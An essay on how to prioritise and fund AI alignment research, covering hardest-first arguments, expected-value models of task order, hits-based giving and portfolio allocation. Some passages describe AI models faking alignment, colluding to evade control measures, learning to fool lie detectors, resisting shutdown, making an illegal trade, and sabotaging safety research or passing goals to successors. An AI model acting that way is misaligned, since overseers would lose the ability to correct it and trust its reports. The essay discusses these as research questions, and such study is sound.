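Suppose a plan has three steps with a 90 percent chance of success each and a fourth with a 5 percent chance, so the whole plan has a 3.6 percent chance. Completing the three easy steps raises this only to 5 percent. Improving the fourth step's chance from 5 to 10 percent raises it to 7.3 percent, even if nobody has started on the other three. The easy steps may take years and produce many good papers, but finishing them gives little evidence about whether the plan will work.

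The three-factor formula can obscure the case for starting with the hardest step, because its tractability factor is based on the percentage of a problem that extra resources would solve. A team that has finished three steps out of four could claim 75 percent, although in an all-or-nothing plan those three steps do no good without the fourth. Funders who rank work by tractability will also tend to pay for the easy steps first, so they learn whether the fourth step can be done only after spending most of the money.

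### What the hard part is supposed to be

Much of this argument comes from people at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest non-profits working on alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, gave the most pessimistic version in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of more than thirty reasons to expect failure. He would expect people to solve alignment if they had a century and could retry as often as they liked. In his view, most of the danger comes from having to get it right on the "first critical try", the first time anybody runs a system that could kill everyone. Developers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but the training they do under safe conditions has to make the dangerous system safe too.

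Yudkowsky considers the reply that researchers could produce future problems early and practise on them, as they do with model organisms. He says this helps to the extent that researchers foresee all the problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the real ones. If ten independent problems each had an 80 percent chance of meeting all three conditions, the chance that all ten did would be 11 percent. The chance would be much higher if a few underlying causes accounted for most of the problems.

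Yudkowsky also argues that nobody knows how to give a system a particular goal, or how to check that it has one, because training only adjusts what the system does. Training corrects a false belief about the world because the belief leads to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that happens to match the intended one in every training situation. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people later invented contraception. This is a single case, and he expects readers to object that training neural networks differs from natural selection.

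Nate Soares, who was running MIRI at the time, defined the hard part more narrowly. He expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities begin to carry over to many new domains but whatever kept it aligned in training does not. In *A central AI alignment problem* he wrote that working out how to aim a powerful AI at anything seems harder to him than deciding where to aim it. His usual example is an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, and the goal doesn't involve morality or obedience, but he thinks we have basically no idea how to build a system that keeps even this goal after the turn.

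In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares went through about a dozen research plans and asked whether each one would help with the hardest part of alignment if it succeeded.

- **Truthful AI.** Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose model of unknown difficulty appeared earlier, was among the supporters of training systems to tell the truth, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that keeping a system truthful through the turn is at least as hard as keeping it aimed at diamond.
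- **Eliciting latent knowledge.** Here a second system, trained alongside the first, reports what the first one knows. Soares expected the reports to fail at the turn, because the first system may form concepts that the second has never met. He compared this to brain scans that decode an ape's vision perfectly well but not a mathematician's thoughts about topology.
- **Narrow AI services.** Engineers would split the work among many limited systems, none of which has goals of its own. Soares thought that the limited systems would either be too weak to matter or contain a general intelligence that somebody still had to align.
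- **Interpretability.** Soares wanted more of it, but thought it would solve the hard problem only if the tools worked on difficult concepts after the turn, the system turned out to be easy to redirect, and researchers understood it well enough to redirect it.

Soares wrote most of these exchanges as imaginary dialogues and warned that he was probably misunderstanding the plans, so they are better evidence of his own view than of what the plans' supporters would say. But his test is useful for a funder, who can use it to consider what a plan's success would be worth separately from whether it will succeed. He approved of work on natural abstractions on that basis, even though he didn't expect it to succeed.

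John Wentworth, who leads that work, looks for "robust bottlenecks", problems that block many different plans. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) he compares his approach to trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940. Nobody then knew which design would work, but any design would have needed quick prototypes and a way to see electric fields and charges inside a material. His candidate bottleneck for alignment is understanding which concepts very different minds will come to share and how a neural network represents them. If researchers understood this, they could find a suitable goal among an AI's own concepts and redirect it towards that goal.

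| Source | The hard part | Why success elsewhere may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Getting alignment right on the first system that could kill everyone | Some fatal problems may not appear in weaker systems |
| Soares | Keeping a system aimed at a chosen goal when its abilities suddenly broaden | Methods that worked before the change may stop working |
| Wentworth | Knowing which concepts different minds share and how a network stores them | People may misread a network's concepts |
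| Agent foundations | Saying exactly what an agent is and what it would mean to aim one | Nobody can test for a property that nobody can define |

### Why a field can drift towards easy problems

Yudkowsky and Wentworth explain differently why capable researchers neglect the hardest part of the problem. Yudkowsky thinks most of them pick problems on which they can appear to succeed, because that gets papers published and keeps the funding coming. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) gives an explanation that doesn't assume cynicism. It imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate between AI systems, produces some small results, and stays enthusiastic and funded.

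Suppose 1,000 people start on a hard problem and 1,000 on an easy one, and each year 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second leave. After three years, 8 people are still on the hard problem and 512 on the easy one, a 64-fold difference that doesn't depend on which problem matters more. A funder who looked at where experts work, or surveyed the people who have published in each area, would get a distorted picture of the problems' importance.

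Wentworth acknowledges that his selection model doesn't show that easy problems are the wrong ones to work on. He assumes that most safety researchers work where progress is easy rather than where it is most needed, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* replied that much of what he describes is correct prioritization by tractability. The model can't settle this dispute because it predicts that researchers will crowd into easy problems whether or not those are the right ones to work on.

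### The theoretical case for agent foundations

Starting with the hard part of the problem doesn't have to mean starting with theory. Hubinger wants to study it with model organisms. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes supervising superhuman systems as a real, unsolved machine learning problem that people can study scientifically as models improve. Arguing for theory therefore also requires arguing that researchers don't yet understand the problem well enough to know what to test.

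MIRI based its agent foundations agenda on that argument. It looked for mathematical descriptions of idealised agents, including ones that are part of the world they reason about, ones that build copies or successors of themselves, and ones that allow people to switch them off. Wentworth illustrates the motive by quoting a fictional conversation from a world that has aeroplanes but no theory of spaceflight. One speaker proposes pointing a craft at the Moon and letting the pilot adjust on the way. The other answers that the right path may not involve pointing at the Moon, and that people are too confused about trajectories for a few more improvements to be enough.

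One of the agenda's problems illustrates this confusion. The task is to write a function that detects whether a detailed physical simulation contains something that reliably copies itself, as a bacterium does. A bacterium's copy is never identical to it atom for atom, so the function needs a definition of "copy" that allows harmless differences but no others. Wentworth thinks finding this definition, which is a problem about abstraction, is about 80 percent of the work.

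He gives a better example of what a good definition can do. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets through stray radio signals, and they design it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. Correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so an adversary can still recover the secrets from more complicated patterns. If the engineers instead ensure that the two signals have zero mutual information, which is true only when they are completely independent, the adversary can learn nothing from the leaked signal.

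A short piece of mathematics shows why this matters for a powerful optimiser. Let $U(x)$ be how good option $x$ really is and $\tilde U(x)$ be the score that an AI maximises, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $x^*$ is the best option and $\tilde x$ is the one with the highest score, then

$$U(\tilde x) \ge \tilde U(\tilde x) - \varepsilon \ge \tilde U(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

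If the score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value everywhere, the AI's choice is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best, however strongly it optimises. The danger comes from regions where the score is badly wrong, because a strong optimiser is likely to find them. A proof about a well-chosen definition covers every situation, including those that nobody thought to test.

Wentworth also claims, in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), that engineering by trial and error works well mainly where people already understand the theory. Deep learning is an awkward case, since engineers have made networks far more capable without an agreed theory of why they work. He answers that the training process found good concepts but left them in a form that people can't see. That is enough for someone who wants a capable model, because benchmarks measure capability directly, but not for someone who needs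 to know which goal the model has.

### Ordering tasks by information per week

In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives a precise version of the argument for starting with the hardest part of a single project. He considers a project whose parts must all succeed. Many people do the easy parts first. Steinhardt used to do this too, but he often found a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and had to throw the easy work away. His rule is to start with whichever task gives the most information per unit of time.

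Suppose a project needs two tasks to succeed. Task A takes 1 week and succeeds with probability 0.9, and task B takes 4 weeks and succeeds with probability 0.3. The team learns whether a task has failed only at the end of it, and stops the project if it has.

| | Start with A | Start with B |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first task | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| Chance of going on to the second | 0.9 | 0.3 |
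| Time on the second task | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| Average total | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 weeks | 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.3 weeks |

The project has a 27 percent chance of success in either order, so the order changes only what a failure costs. Starting with B saves 0.3 weeks on average, or a day and a half of work. In general, the team should start with the task that has the larger value of

$$\frac{1-p}{t}$$

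where $p$ is the task's chance of success and $t$ is the time it takes. This is 0.1 for A and 0.175 for B. If B took 8 weeks its value would fall to about 0.09, and the team should start with A, although B would still be by far the harder task. "Hardest first" is therefore a misleading summary of the rule, which favours tasks that are both likely to fail and quick to do so.

Failures often show up partway through a task. Steinhardt handles this by assuming that they arrive at a constant rate, which he calculates as

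$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(1/p)}{t}$$

The rate is 0.11 a week for A and 0.30 for B. On this assumption, the average project takes 2.6 weeks if the team starts with B and 3.0 weeks if it starts with A, so the advantage of starting with B is larger.

The team can save more time by running a quick test for signs that B will fail before attempting it in full. Suppose a one-week pilot would expose half of the cases in which B fails. It would stop the project 35 percent of the time, and the average total would be 1 + 0.65 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.9 weeks, even though the pilot adds a week to every project that succeeds. Steinhardt recommends checking every component this way before building any of them. In theoretical work, the equivalent is to look for a counterexample before trying to write the proof.

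### From one project to a whole field

The calculation assumed that the team knows when B has failed. Theorists can often tell that a particular proposal has failed, because one counterexample is enough, but it is much harder to tell that a whole approach has failed. MIRI tried without success to solve the shutdown problem. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that accepting shutdown conflicts with the way goal-directed reasoning works, but a few people working for a few years could also easily have missed a solution that exists. Steinhardt warns about the same mistake in ordinary research, where someone tries one version of an idea and concludes that the idea doesn't work. A sound argument that every version would fail for the same reason is much stronger evidence than a few failed attempts.

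Slow recognition of failure can reverse the order. Suppose B still takes 4 weeks when it succeeds, but a team working on a doomed version needs $T$ weeks to realise it. The average total is then

$$\text{B first: } 1.5 + 0.7T \qquad\qquad \text{A first: } 2.08 + 0.63T$$

When $T$ is 4, these give the original 4.3 and 4.6 weeks. Once $T$ passes about 8 weeks, starting with A takes less time. In theoretical alignment work, $T$ may be much longer than that. Soares guessed in 2022 that, at the pace of the previous decade, research of this kind would take a century to produce enough understanding of minds to align them. A researcher who began on a doomed approach could spend a whole career on it.

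The rule also assumes that the team can choose the order freely. Fujimura's cancer researchers could not, and anyone who insisted on starting with the hardest question in 1960 would mostly have waited for the tools. Part of Wentworth's own agenda also depends on earlier work. One of his two routes to understanding abstraction is to train several neural networks on data from the physical world and look inside them for concepts they share. He can do this only because other people developed the networks and many of the tools for examining them.

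A commenter on *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) explained that Wentworth tends to choose the harder problem because solving it would also solve the easier ones, so that anyone who solved abstraction would also have solved interpretability. If that is right, people who begin with interpretability are doing work that a later result would replace. But if interpretability is what makes abstraction solvable, they are building the tools for it. Which of these is true matters more for the order of work than how hard either problem is.

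A field also has many people, who can work on different steps at the same time. In the example, two teams doing A and B in parallel would use 5 weeks of labour, compared with an average of 4.3 for a single team starting with B, but they would finish within 4 weeks. If the deadline were four and a half weeks away, only the parallel teams could succeed, since a single team needs 5 weeks to complete both steps in either order. So even someone who accepts Soares's account of the hard part has a reason to want some people on the easy steps now, as long as enough people are on the hard one.

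Finally, Steinhardt's rule saves time because a team can drop a doomed project and start another. But if researchers discovered that they couldn't solve the hard part of alignment, companies would not automatically stop building more powerful systems, so the discovery would help only if it persuaded somebody, such as a government, to intervene. The easy steps may also be useful even if the plan fails. Suppose the whole plan is worth 100 units and each of the three easy steps in the opening example is worth 2 by itself. Finishing them adds 6 units directly and only 1.4 by improving the plan's odds. The argument for starting with the hardest part shows that easy steps don't bring the plan much closer to success, but it doesn't show that they lack direct value. Yudkowsky would answer that this value comes to nothing if everyone dies, so its weight depends on how likely that is.

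### If the hard part is somewhere else

An agenda aimed at the hardest part of the problem depends on having identified that part correctly. If a team has a 40 percent chance of having identified the bottleneck and a 5 percent chance of solving the problem it identified, its chance of removing the bottleneck is 2 percent. Wentworth and Soares agree on a good deal, yet Soares doubts the key hypothesis behind natural abstractions. Wentworth has also changed his own target. *The Plan*, his first version, proposed sorting out the field's confusions about agency and then building an AI that learns human values. By 2023 he had changed the second step to finding a goal among the AI's existing concepts, and his research had concentrated on abstraction. Exploratory research should change in this way, but the changes give a funder less reason to treat any single diagnosis as settled.

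One compromise is to work on the hardest difficulty that somebody can describe in a concrete case. Wentworth gives an example in which an AI might tamper with the sensors that people use to check its work. People would then lose the signal they need to notice the problem, measure it or train against it. A general warning about a sharp left turn is harder to use because it counts equally against nearly every plan, and a researcher who changes a plan in response can't check whether the change helped. But finding the concrete description may itself be the hardest part, and people who wait for somebody else to supply it could spend all their time on difficulties that are already easy to describe.

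Experience with current models may not settle where the hard part is. Soares insists that his view doesn't predict much more warning than people have already had, so good behaviour in today's systems is only weak evidence against him. Suppose models at this stage have a 90 percent chance of behaving well if his view is right and a 99 percent chance if a more optimistic view is right. Someone who started with even odds on the two views would still put 48 percent on his after seeing models behave well. His position is consistent, but people who hold it can't easily find out if it is wrong.

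Theorists do get some feedback. Wentworth expects natural concepts to exist in ordinary physical systems, so he can check his mathematics there. In a box of gas, collisions soon wipe out any detailed knowledge of where the molecules are going, so any observer, even a superintelligence, can predict the gas's later behaviour only from its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. *The Plan − 2025 Update* also discusses why almost every technical drawing, from circuits to flow charts, consists of boxes joined by lines. A commenter suggested instead that people draw such diagrams because they can't keep track of many interacting causes. Nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, although a computer simulation can produce the answer. Someone can raise an objection like this in an afternoon, and it can show a theorist that a pattern comes from how people think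 rather than from the world.

A theory that fits gases and circuits might still not help anyone direct an AI toward a chosen goal. Another commenter on the same post suspects that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds are built, so an AI may not share them even if it shares our concept of energy. Supporters of theory therefore also have to assume that their results transfer, in their case from idealised agents and simple physical systems to trained networks. They have had fewer chances to check this assumption than people who experiment on models have had to check theirs. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious approach to alignment, which may be true even if no existing line of research is close to reaching them.

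Yudkowsky complains that the safety field has no way to recognise real progress if it happens. The complaint applies at least as strongly to theoretical work, which has no score to improve and no misbehaving model to fix. Steinhardt's rule applies to any project, so a funder can reduce the problem by asking a theoretical team what it could find out in the next few months that would make it give up its approach. Wentworth's team could name a physical system that its mathematics ought to describe, and a team working on the shutdown problem could name a condition that it would try to prove impossible. A team that can't name anything may still be right about where the hard part lies, but a funder can't tell its slow progress from failure.

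## The case for funding many agendas at once

People who favour testable agendas and people who want to start with the hardest part disagree about what kind of problem alignment is. A funder who can't settle that disagreement can still pay for both kinds of work. The case for doing so is that nobody knows how hard alignment is, agendas fail for different reasons, and a few large successes can make up for many failures.

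### Hits-based giving

In a 2016 post on "hits-based giving", the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) described how successes can make up for failures. It compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so the foundation considered them equally promising. It was willing to support work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail if the possible gain was large enough.

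If a funder makes only ten of the risky grants, there is a 35 percent chance that all of them fail. With fifty, the chance is about 0.5 percent. Making more grants lowers this risk without changing the average number of deaths prevented per dollar.

The post's main evidence is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields that led to the Green Revolution, which people often credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for the crucial early research behind the contraceptive pill. The foundation that published the post conceded that these examples might suffer from survivorship bias, but replied that McCormick and the others would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their issues. A short list of philanthropists doesn't establish the hit rate, which depends on how many risky grants they and their peers made.

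*How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to anyone who carried it out. Funders still tend to argue from their successes. Manifund, a platform that lets selected individuals make grants, claims in *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". One of those successes is the $143,000 that four donors gave in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research organisation that later merged with a much larger one. This shows that a small grant can help build an organisation. But the organisation's growth is evidence that other funders liked it, and the grant can't be called a hit in the sense that the Green Revolution was until the research makes AI safer.

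Hits-based giving also conflicts with ranking agendas by expert survey. Open Philanthropy wanted few people to make each decision because it thought compromises among many people are usually reasonable but seldom extraordinary. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, formally verified AI got a middling average for tractability because the experts were sharply divided. A funder who ranks areas by average would pass over it, while a hits-based funder would talk to the enthusiasts, look for the strongest objections, and perhaps fund one of the enthusiasts.

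### Easy, intermediate and very hard cases

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases for how difficult alignment could be, each of which calls for different work.

| Case | What would be true | What Anthropic says it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Existing methods, such as RLHF (training on people's judgements of a model's outputs), are already largely sufficient | Research on misuse, bias, automation and shifts in power, and help for policymakers |
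| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Improving existing training methods if the problem is fairly easy, and interpretability if it is harder |
| Very hard | Nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people | Evidence that safety methods fail, and a public warning so that institutions can prevent the development of such systems |

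Anthropic also describes a case slightly less difficult than the very hard one, in which the world would put its effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

Anthropic doesn't say how probable each case is. It aims its research mainly at the intermediate cases because that is where it expects research to make the most difference. The argument is easier to see with numbers. Let $p_i$ be the probability of case $i$, $r_i$ the chance of catastrophe in that case without more research, and $r_i'$ the chance with it. The total reduction in risk is

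$$\sum_i p_i\,(r_i - r_i')$$

The figures below are invented.

| Case | Probability | Risk without more research | Risk with it | Reduction in overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.3 points |
| Intermediate | 50% | 30% | 20% | 5.0 points |
| Very hard | 20% | 90% | 89% | 0.2 points |

Overall risk falls from 33.6 to 28.1 percent. The very hard case accounts for more than half of the original risk but less than 4 percent of the reduction, while the intermediate case accounts for 91 percent of the reduction. If a pessimist swapped the probabilities of those two cases, the intermediate case would still account for 71 percent of the reduction. So two people can disagree substantially about how likely disaster is and still agree about which research to fund.

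The risk-reduction column is the weak point because it is as hard to estimate as tractability. Someone who thinks ten years of work on a theory of agents would cut the risk in the very hard case from 90 to 60 percent would get 6 points from that case and put most of the money there. People also have reasons to favour particular values. For example, Anthropic builds advanced models and studies their safety, and a company that does both has the most to contribute in the intermediate case.

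The weighting also applies only to the choice of research. Anthropic warns that the very hard case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems exist, and concludes that it should act as though alignment may be very hard until it has sufficient evidence to the contrary. A company could therefore reasonably direct its research at the intermediate case and still assume that alignment may be very hard when it decides whether to release a model.

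### Research that shows which case holds

Research that does nothing to solve alignment can still be valuable if it shows how hard alignment is. In the table, trying to solve the very hard case reduces overall risk by 0.2 percentage points. Suppose that, if this case holds, a different project has a 10 percent chance of producing evidence strong enough to make governments stop the development of dangerous systems. Suppose also that stopping would cut the risk from 90 to 10 percent. Since the very hard case has a 20 percent probability, the project would reduce expected overall risk by 0.2 × 0.1 × 80 = 1.6 points, eight times as much.

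This benefit depends on someone acting on the evidence. If the chance of finding the evidence and persuading governments is below 1.25 percent, the project is worth less than the direct attempt. Researchers might also raise a false alarm in one of the other cases, and governments would then give up the benefits of AI needlessly. Researchers who propose this kind of work should therefore say who would act on the result and how convincing it would have to be.

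Anthropic expects that if its training methods go well, its models will appear aligned even on very hard tests. That could mean that alignment is easy, or that the models have learned to act aligned when they aren't, and good behaviour in tests may not show which. Anthropic thinks that distinguishing the two is nearly impossible with other approaches but "merely very difficult" with interpretability, which is one reason it calls interpretability a big, risky bet worth making.

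In July 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before, announced that Coefficient Giving had committed $160 million to it (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution will either make progress towards alignment that people can trust with more confidence or look for evidence of why alignment is hard. This resembles the no-lose experiments that physicists favour. To guarantee a useful result either way, though, the research has to produce something definite when it fails, such as a proof that a whole class of methods can't work. Several years without a solution would be much weaker evidence.

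### Dividing the money

Funding several agendas does more good than funding one because each extra dollar given to an agenda achieves less than the last. Without these diminishing returns, a funder who cares only about the average amount of good done should give all the money to whichever agenda looks best, however unsure the funder is.

Suppose returns are logarithmic, and let $w_i$ be the benefit of each doubling of agenda $i$'s money. If $R_i$ is the money that agenda $i$ gets from all sources and $B$ is the total, the best division is

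$$R_i = B \cdot \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose doubling an agenda's funding is worth 5 units for interpretability, 3 for controlling untrusted models and 2 for agent foundations. The best way to divide $100 million is then $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. If other funders already provide $45 million for interpretability, $5 million for control and nothing for agent foundations, a foundation with the remaining $50 million should give $5 million to interpretability, $25 million to control and $20 million to agent foundations. Ninety percent of its money would go to agendas it considers less valuable than interpretability.

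Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, describes a similar practice in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The organisation has historically tried to equalise what the last dollar achieves in each area. But he adds that many of its best grants first needed someone to recruit a founder, and were then far better than the minimum it would accept. The formula does not account for this because it assumes that each agenda already has a team ready to use the money.

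AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, has argued for funding neglected approaches. Researchers have explored only a small part of the possible ways to align AI, so the best may be among those hardly anyone has tried, and a funder could back many of them cheaply. If twenty independent approaches each have a 2 percent chance of success, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one works.

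Open Philanthropy gave the main reply to the neglected-approaches argument in 2016, when it warned that a funder who looks for exciting projects without other backers will tend to find those that others "have chosen not to support for good reasons". Suppose that 20 percent of new approaches are good, and that an informed funder rejects 80 percent of the bad ones and 30 percent of the good ones. An approach that two such funders have independently rejected has only about a 3 percent chance of being good, while one that nobody has assessed still has a 20 percent chance. So the argument is strong for ideas that nobody has looked at and weak for ideas that informed people have rejected. Applicants could show which kind of idea they have by naming anyone who has considered it and explaining why they dropped it.

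Funders find unexamined ideas partly by accepting applications from anyone. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives this as a reason for the new fund's open applications. The fund expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. It replaces a fund that has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. The new fund's grants will typically be under $150,000, and it expects most of them to achieve little or nothing.

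### How funders choose now

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* keeps the example of the two $1 million grants but is more cautious than the 2016 post. The funder suspects that its estimates are more often too high than too low, and says this can be a practical reason to prefer a safer grant even when the estimates favor a risky one. It still judges importance, neglectedness and tractability, and doesn't require strong evidence or consensus. It also looks for teams with strong track records, asks its staff to forecast each grant's chance of success, and doesn't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. That last rule will tend to exclude theoretical work while researchers are still trying to define the problem.

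Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team also applies the criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a placement with the team for people training in AI safety, lists writing assessments based on these criteria and interviewing outside experts among the tasks.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* describes in more detail what the team wanted in 2025, when it planned to spend about $40 million across 21 research areas.

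| Preference | Areas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Especially eager to fund | 8 | Tests of systems for controlling misaligned models; experiments on models that pretend to be aligned; practical uses of interpretability |
| Ordinary | 10 | Monitoring a model's internal activity; removing dangerous knowledge; theory of how models generalise |
| High bar | 3 | New, more transparent model designs; conceptual work on risk; entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence |

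The funder said the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not an objective ranking. Spending on technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Berger attributes this increase largely to the call. According to Berger, more capable models had made safety experiments more tractable, so the main shortages by then were of money and talent. But the list set a high bar for entirely new approaches to superintelligence, where researchers would need the most freedom to try unlikely ideas.

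The UK government's AI Security Institute also spreads its money widely. Its Alignment Project has £27 million for some 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. That lets many small teams explore different ideas, but a grant of that size would pay for only a few years of work by one or two people, so a project that needs a large team or a lot of computing would need other funding.

### Failures that happen together

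Suppose each of 60 projects has a 5 percent chance of solving an important problem. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 percent. Now suppose they all rely on one assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 10 percent chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed. Each project still has a 5 percent chance overall, and the expected number of successes is still three, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 50 percent.

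How much a shared assumption matters depends on how much each additional success adds. If each project would make AI a little safer whatever happened to the others, the average benefit is the same with or without the shared assumption. If the field needs one method that works and a second would add little, the shared assumption reduces the portfolio's value by almost half.

Many current agendas seem to share assumptions. Open Philanthropy points out in its 2025 call that most techniques that might make early advanced systems safe rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely, and on its being too short-sighted to pursue goals far beyond its training. Human feedback fails if a model can deceive the people who rate it. Control methods might fail if models can collude undetected or reliably tell a test from a real opportunity. One change in what models can do could therefore defeat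 both approaches, even though a portfolio containing them looks varied. The only evidence for this is the funder's judgement, and nobody has measured how closely the failures of different agendas are linked.

A funder could sort agendas by the assumptions they depend on, then check, for each assumption, whether any agenda would still work if it were false. Estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure requires that structure to be readable, but it may not require people to detect every deceptive statement the model makes. Agent foundations requires its idealised agents to resemble real systems. Adding one agenda that depends on a different assumption can improve the portfolio more than adding ten that share the most common one, even if each of the ten is more likely to succeed.

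Funders can share mistakes too. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving supplied about $400 million of the roughly $550 million that the listed funders gave to AI safety in 2025. These figures are best guesses that cover more than technical research and may count some money twice, but they suggest that one organisation's judgement shapes most philanthropic funding for AI safety. If its staff misjudge an agenda, the researchers pursuing it have few other places to seek funding.

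### Too few experienced people

An agenda also needs people who can tell a promising result from a misleading one, and funders can't quickly produce more of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a field has 20 such researchers, and that an agenda has a 1 percent chance of succeeding with one of them working on it, 5 percent with two, and 8 percent with four.

| Number of agendas | Experienced researchers on each | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
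|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1% | 18% |
| 10 | 2 | 5% | 40% |
| 5 | 4 | 8% | 34% |

Ten agendas are better than five, but twenty are much worse than ten, because each would then have only one expert, who can't both do the work and supervise beginners. The best number depends on the minimum supervision each agenda needs, which probably differs. A theorist may need only one good colleague, while a team that trains large models needs people with many different skills.

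There is little direct evidence about the supply of research supervisors, but funders report a similar shortage of grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, claims that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. The grantmaker says that new graduates have done well in the job, but that the organisation can hire only so many before it needs more experienced managers.

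Several commenters doubted the claim. One named five organisations that could each use another $10 million and asked why Coefficient Giving didn't fund them. The grantmaker answered that some organisations want other funders, some would spend the extra money on work below the required standard, and some are waiting for staff to review them. Another commenter estimated that there are about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, and doubted that 28 people per grantmaker was an overwhelming load. A colleague at Coefficient Giving thought 1,400 was too low and said that creating new organisations is one of the team's top priorities and takes a lot of time. According to the original post, it takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing old grants, so the shortage of grantmakers probably matters most when a funder tries to widen its portfolio.

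Coefficient Giving has responded partly by making larger grants. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it says it wants to make large grants from the start when it is highly confident in them. Its commitment to Resolution exceeds everything it gave to technical safety in 2025, although the money may last several years. Staff can examine one large grant more closely than 200 small ones, but more of the portfolio then depends on one organisation's research judgement. Resolution will receive $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing.

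## The case against funding more alignment research

Spreading money over many agendas makes sense if each might help and the worst outcome is a wasted grant. Some people who know the field well doubt this. Some think existing methods will be enough, so more research would add little. Others think alignment research can make the danger worse. Still others think it can't finish before dangerous systems arrive, so people who want to lower the risk should try to slow AI development. These objections can't all be right, because alignment can't be both nearly solved and too far off to finish in time, but any one of them, if correct, would be a reason to turn down a grant.

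### Existing methods may be enough

Garriga-Alonso, who thinks developers can recover from failed attempts at alignment, told Transformer that he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He gives his evidence in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*. The classic worry was that training an AI harder on an imperfect measure of what people want would make it value things that people don't. Developers have since trained models much harder, but he thinks the models have only become better at following their developers' intentions.

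Garriga-Alonso bases part of his case on experiments that others cite as warnings. In one, by Apollo Research, an AI trading agent under pressure from its colleagues makes an illegal trade on inside information. Garriga-Alonso reads the colleagues' messages as hints that they wanted the trade. The agent almost never made the trade when its instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour, and almost always did when they strongly encouraged it. In a 2025 experiment, Cundy and Gleave built a detector that looks for signs of lying in a model's internal activity, then trained the model to satisfy it. Lies fell from 25 to 5 percent, and the model didn't learn to fool the detector, even though the detector wasn't updated during training.

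He also answers the objection that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He says they are also too weak to hide plans for a takeover, yet nobody has found such plans in their written reasoning. He sees no reason for them to appear suddenly later, and he expects each aligned model to help supervise the next.

The trading result shows that models follow clear instructions, which helps only if somebody has thought to give them. The detector result is more impressive, but a model that lies 5 percent of the time would lie at least once in 64 percent of tasks with twenty independent chances to lie. Hubinger has replied to Garriga-Alonso that researchers may learn to detect misalignment without being able to remove it, since training against a detector can teach a model to evade detection. He mainly fears that a misaligned model that helps design its successor could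 pass on its own goals. This would be harder to spot than a takeover plot, and the model might sabotage the research just by reversing the sign of a few results.

In Peirce's terms, Garriga-Alonso thinks the average return on alignment research has been high and the marginal return is now low. He describes himself as fairly convinced, not certain. He wants developers to keep doing the obvious work, and has told Hubinger that the field would be in terrible shape if everyone quit at once. He would move people to problems such as factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism and the danger that one person gains permanent power. A funder could accept this argument for faults that companies already fix and still fund research on long-horizon training, where Hubinger expects trouble.

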